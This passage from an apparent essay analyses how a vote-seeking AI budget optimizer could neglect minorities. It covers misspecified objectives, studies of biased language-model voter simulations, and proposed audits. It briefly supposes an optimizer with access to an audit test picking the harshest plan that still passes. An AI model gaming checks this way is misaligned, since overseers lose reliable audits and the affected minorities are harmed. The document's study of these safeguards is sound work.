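| Floor | Each of three voters gets | Each of two voters gets | Chance of winning, *k* = 5 | Chance of winning, *k* = 20 |
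|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 0 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26.7 | 10 | 55% | 99% |
| 15 | 23.3 | 15 | 48% | 87% |

An equal split wins half the time at any *k*. With a floor of 15, the optimizer can't improve on that by pushing two voters down to the floor when *k* = 5, but it can when *k* = 20. This second kind of protection therefore weakens as the system gets better at predicting votes.

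Somebody has to set the floor, and the budget has to cover it. If the total fell to 70 units, no plan could give five people 15 each.

### Extra weight for the worst off

Developers can also reward the system for helping people who have little. One way is to replace the count of votes with the sum of the square roots of the five shares:

√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + √*x*₃ + √*x*₄ + √*x*₅

An extra unit adds more to this sum when it goes to someone with a small share. Giving 33.3 units to each of three voters scores 17.3, while giving 20 to each of the five voters scores 22.4, the highest possible score with 100 units. The optimizer therefore gives each voter 20. An objective that counts only the smallest share leads to the same plan.

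The two formulas disagree when helping the worst off means large losses for everyone else. In the college-advice example, the square-root formula rejects a change that gives low-income students one point and takes 19 from everybody else, while the other formula accepts it.

Neither formula rewards the system for winning the vote, and an equal split only ties with the rival plan. A developer who wants the system to win and also protect the losers could reward the chance of winning, plus some amount for each unit in the smallest share. If every offer above 20 units is sure to win that voter's support, even a tiny reward for the smallest share protects the losers. A plan that gives three voters 21 units each and the other two 18.5 each is as sure to win as one that gives those two nothing, and it scores higher.

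When votes are uncertain, protecting every voter lowers the chance of winning. At *k* = 5, giving two voters nothing raises that chance from 50% to 80%. The optimizer does this if the developer values a unit of the smallest share at less than about 1.5 percentage points of winning chance. Above that value, it chooses equal shares. Plans in between score worse than one of these two, so a small error in setting the value could leave two people with nothing.

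### Rules that cannot name anyone

Koster and colleagues built their system to be "slot equivariant", meaning that swapping two players' data also swaps their payouts. It therefore could not learn a rule such as "never distribute anything to Player 2". It also had no memory, so it could not penalize a player for earlier rounds. But its input included the number of coins each player started with, and one version neglected whichever player started with the most.

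If the five voters look identical in the data, a rule of this kind has to give each of them 20, unless it can pick three winners at random. Real people's data always differ, and the differences often reveal traits a developer has tried to hide. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), language models classified voters in Florida and North Carolina by race. Estimates based on these guesses of the gaps between white and minority voters were off by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with 5.6 for an older method that uses surnames and neighbourhoods. As with electoral maps, removing race from a system's data is therefore not enough to ensure equal treatment.

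The economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton proposed a broader restriction in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998). They argued that a constitution should let majorities act only through general rules that treat everyone alike, such as a single tax rate for all incomes and an equal payment to every person. A majority would then have to pay any tax it imposed. In the five-voter budget, each voter would receive 20 units.

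A rule written in general terms can still single out a group. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 own their homes while voters 4 and 5 rent. A law that pays 33.3 units to every homeowner names nobody but has the same effect as one that lists voters 1, 2 and 3. Human legislators have to think of such a criterion, whereas an optimizer can try thousands. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each resident, there are 9,120 ways to define a group by three of them, such as renters under 30 without a car.

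A stricter rule could allow only equal payments to everyone. That would stop the homeowner law, but it would also forbid giving 30 units to the voter who fell ill, along with every disability benefit.

### What the objective leaves out

All these constraints apply only to things that somebody has thought to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources. They prove that if the machine's search settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could score higher by lowering that feature a little further and using the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

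Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, the system raises those two to 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, so the total falls to 14.1.

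A second theorem describes when the loss has no limit. Roughly, this requires that pushing any feature far enough eventually does more harm than good, and that at least one omitted feature can fall very low.

A system that seeks a majority pushes down the shares of people whose votes it doesn't need, as it would push down features omitted from its objective. A floor raises the lowest value those shares can take, but the system still pushes them towards it. A floor on money also doesn't protect anything else. If the system has to pay voters 4 and 5 at least 15 units, it can still close their bus route or put the town's waste dump beside them, and spend the savings on the other three. Protecting bus routes as well would make it more likely to choose the dump.

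Some interests can safely be left out of the objective. For example, omitting the minority's need for clean air will not by itself make the air worse if the majority breathes it too. The theorem also assumes that the system can always score higher by getting more of what it is rewarded for, which is not true once it is certain of winning.

Longer lists of protected things help, but no list is complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to writing contracts, where people cannot turn everything they intend into enforceable terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to handle an incomplete list. In the first, the machine could keep every omitted feature exactly as it is, so that any rise in its score is a real improvement. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted features are numerous and partly unknown. This approach also favours the existing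 arrangement. If voters 4 and 5 must stay at 20 units, the optimizer cannot give the others any more.

The alternative is to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals, the person looks at what has changed and tells the machine to pursue the features that now matter most relative to the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves outcomes if the machine wastes nothing, lets the person change its objective, and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can react. A benefits formula that changes every week would fail the last condition if officials learned of its effects only at the end of the year.

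### Simulated voters

Officials can correct only the harm they know about. Researchers now often use language models to predict how groups of people will vote or answer surveys, because asking real people is slow and expensive. If the predictions are wrong about a minority, they mislead both the system that designs a policy and anyone who uses them to check it.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared answers from four 2023 language models with those of 3,200 people. For some groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to its members' own answers. Answering as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 responded to a question about immigration by mentioning that it could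 not fully see images of crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied too little within each group, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training that rewards the most likely text.

More recent models also exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer survey questions as people with particular characteristics. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among the simulated ones. In half of the American cases, the models would have picked the wrong group as the one with the strongest views on an issue. Larger models did no better. These errors are easy to miss because the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers fairly well when asked for it directly.

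The same mistake can make a model understate the variety within groups and exaggerate the differences between them. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a model that gives every member the group's most common answer will report 100% and 0% support. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), studies consistently find that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups.

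Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested predictions of real votes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model short profiles of 5,141 Americans who had reported voting for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. Both models got about 85% of the votes right, and their overall Democratic shares were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points. The errors for some groups were much larger:

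| Group | Error in Claude's Democratic share | Error in Llama's Democratic share |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Within 1 point | Within 1 point |
| Men | 10.6 points too low | 2.7 points too low |
| Voters with at most a high school education | 10.8 points too low | 6.3 points too low |
| Native American voters | 13.5 points too high | 13.6 points too high |

The last row is the least certain, since the sample included only 89 Native American voters. Asking again did not help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people. Qi and colleagues then told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. That instruction roughly doubled its error for Native American voters, from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

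Removing demographic details from the profiles made some predictions more accurate and others less so. Without gender, Claude's largest error for a gender group fell by 42%, and without education, its largest error for an education group fell by 64%. But without race, its predicted Democratic share among Black voters went from nearly right to 18.5 points too low. Withholding race may therefore restrain a system that hands out money, but make a system that predicts votes less accurate about the people the omission is meant to protect.

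Studies elsewhere have found similar gaps. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 poorly simulated the views on capitalism held by Chinese people with low incomes or no college degree. People with low incomes made up 43.9% of the population studied, so a group can be large and still be poorly simulated. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites earlier work on Singapore in which simulations were most accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best simulator scored 0.85 for matching the structure of all respondents' answers but 0.40 for conservatives, the smallest political group in the sample. The score for conservatives is very uncertain.

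Such errors could lead a vote-seeking system to neglect a group. If 40% of the group's members might support a plan but the simulation estimates 5%, the system would predict few votes to gain there and spend its money on other groups, much as parties in Lindbeck and Weibull's model neglect committed voters. None of these studies used its simulated voters to design a policy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

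Better data reduce the problem. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. Simulations based on demographic facts matched 60.4% of a person's survey answers. Adding the interviews and other survey answers raised this to 72.8%, which is close to the 79.5% of answers that people repeated two weeks later. But the extra data did not improve predictions of choices in games with real money, where the simulated people remained more rational than real ones. This is a serious gap for a system that divides budgets, and Koster and colleagues' rational mechanism probably failed for a similar reason.

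### Checks before adoption

Reporting who gains and who loses is the most established check. The British Treasury publishes estimates of how its budgets affect households at different income levels, and Canada requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use an automated decision system. For a majority-seeking system, auditors should also break the results down by how the system expects people to vote, though this is only a proposal. They should use its prediction of how each person would vote if both plans offered them the same amount of money. Otherwise the check proves little, because people who lose from a plan tend to vote against it for that reason. If people with similar needs and incomes fare differently according to their political leanings, the system is probably favoring some groups to win votes.

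Auditors have to look at particular groups as well as a summary figure. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) simulated votes on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland, and Toulouse, France, with trained software agents in place of residents. The agents compromised on cheaper projects, and the outcomes were more satisfying and more equal than in the actual votes. But a measure of inequality can improve while the same few people stay at the bottom.

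Small groups can show large differences by chance. To account for this when they split racial groups by gender, Qi and colleagues shuffled the gender labels 1,000 times to see how large the worst error would be if gender made no difference. Claude's actual error was larger than this in 2012 and 2016 but not in 2020. Auditors could test a policy's gains and losses in the same way. If official records don't include race, auditors could estimate it with language models, as *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* does. But those models' mistakes about Black voters varied with neighbourhood income and education, so an audit could still miss losses in some places.

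Auditors can also swap the labels of two groups, run the system again and see whether the result changes. Researchers have long used a similar test on employers. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers comparable résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An AI system that isn't given the group labels passes this test automatically, even if it uses rent or postcode to the same effect. Swapping voters' political leanings while keeping their needs and incomes the same would be more informative. If the money moves with the leanings, the system is using it to buy votes. Nobody appears to have tried this on a system that designs policies, and it would require access to the system itself.

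A third check compares the proposal with many others that meet the same goals, as researchers and courts have done with electoral maps. For a budget, auditors would generate plans with the same cost and predicted votes, then see whether the chosen plan is unusually hard on anyone. In the five-voter budget where votes are certain, a plan that gives two people nothing would stand out because other plans give them up to 18.5 units each.

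The check would have the same problems for budgets as it has for maps. Whoever lists the goals can exclude every plan that is less harsh on the minority, and a plan can be typical but still bad if most alternatives are bad too. An optimizer that has access to the test can also choose the harshest plan that still passes as typical. For budgets and benefits, this check too is only a proposal.

Recording who loses from each proposal would reveal harm that no single audit shows. Suppose two of the five voters lose each year. If the losers were chosen at random, a given voter would have about a 1 in 80 chance of losing at least eight times in ten years, and the chance of this happening to at least one of the five would be about 1 in 16. Such a record would justify an investigation, though it would not prove bias. Hajnal and colleagues did a similar analysis of past ballot measures in California,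 but routinely tracking an AI system's proposals remains an idea. Tracking also conflicts with blindness. Koster and colleagues left out memory partly to protect players' privacy, but a system without memory cannot make up for a loss it imposed last year.

Human policymakers can also keep the final decision, as Koster and colleagues recommended. In their plan, researchers choose which rival policies the system must beat and study the policy it designs. The lack of memory also helps here, because it keeps the policy simple enough to draw on a single chart. But elected officials answer to the same majority whose votes the system is meant to win, and they may willingly approve a plan that burdens the minority. Swiss councils treated citizenship applicants better than assemblies did mainly because a court could check the councils' reasons.

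Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue for involving the public earlier. The people affected would first decide whether to use an AI system for a task at all, and then have a say in its data, objective and other design choices. They also suggest that auditors could judge AI systems by the formal criteria that theorists use to judge voting rules. The paper proposes a framework and does not test it. Even with this involvement, a minority that would lose the vote on a policy could also lose the vote on what the system should optimize.
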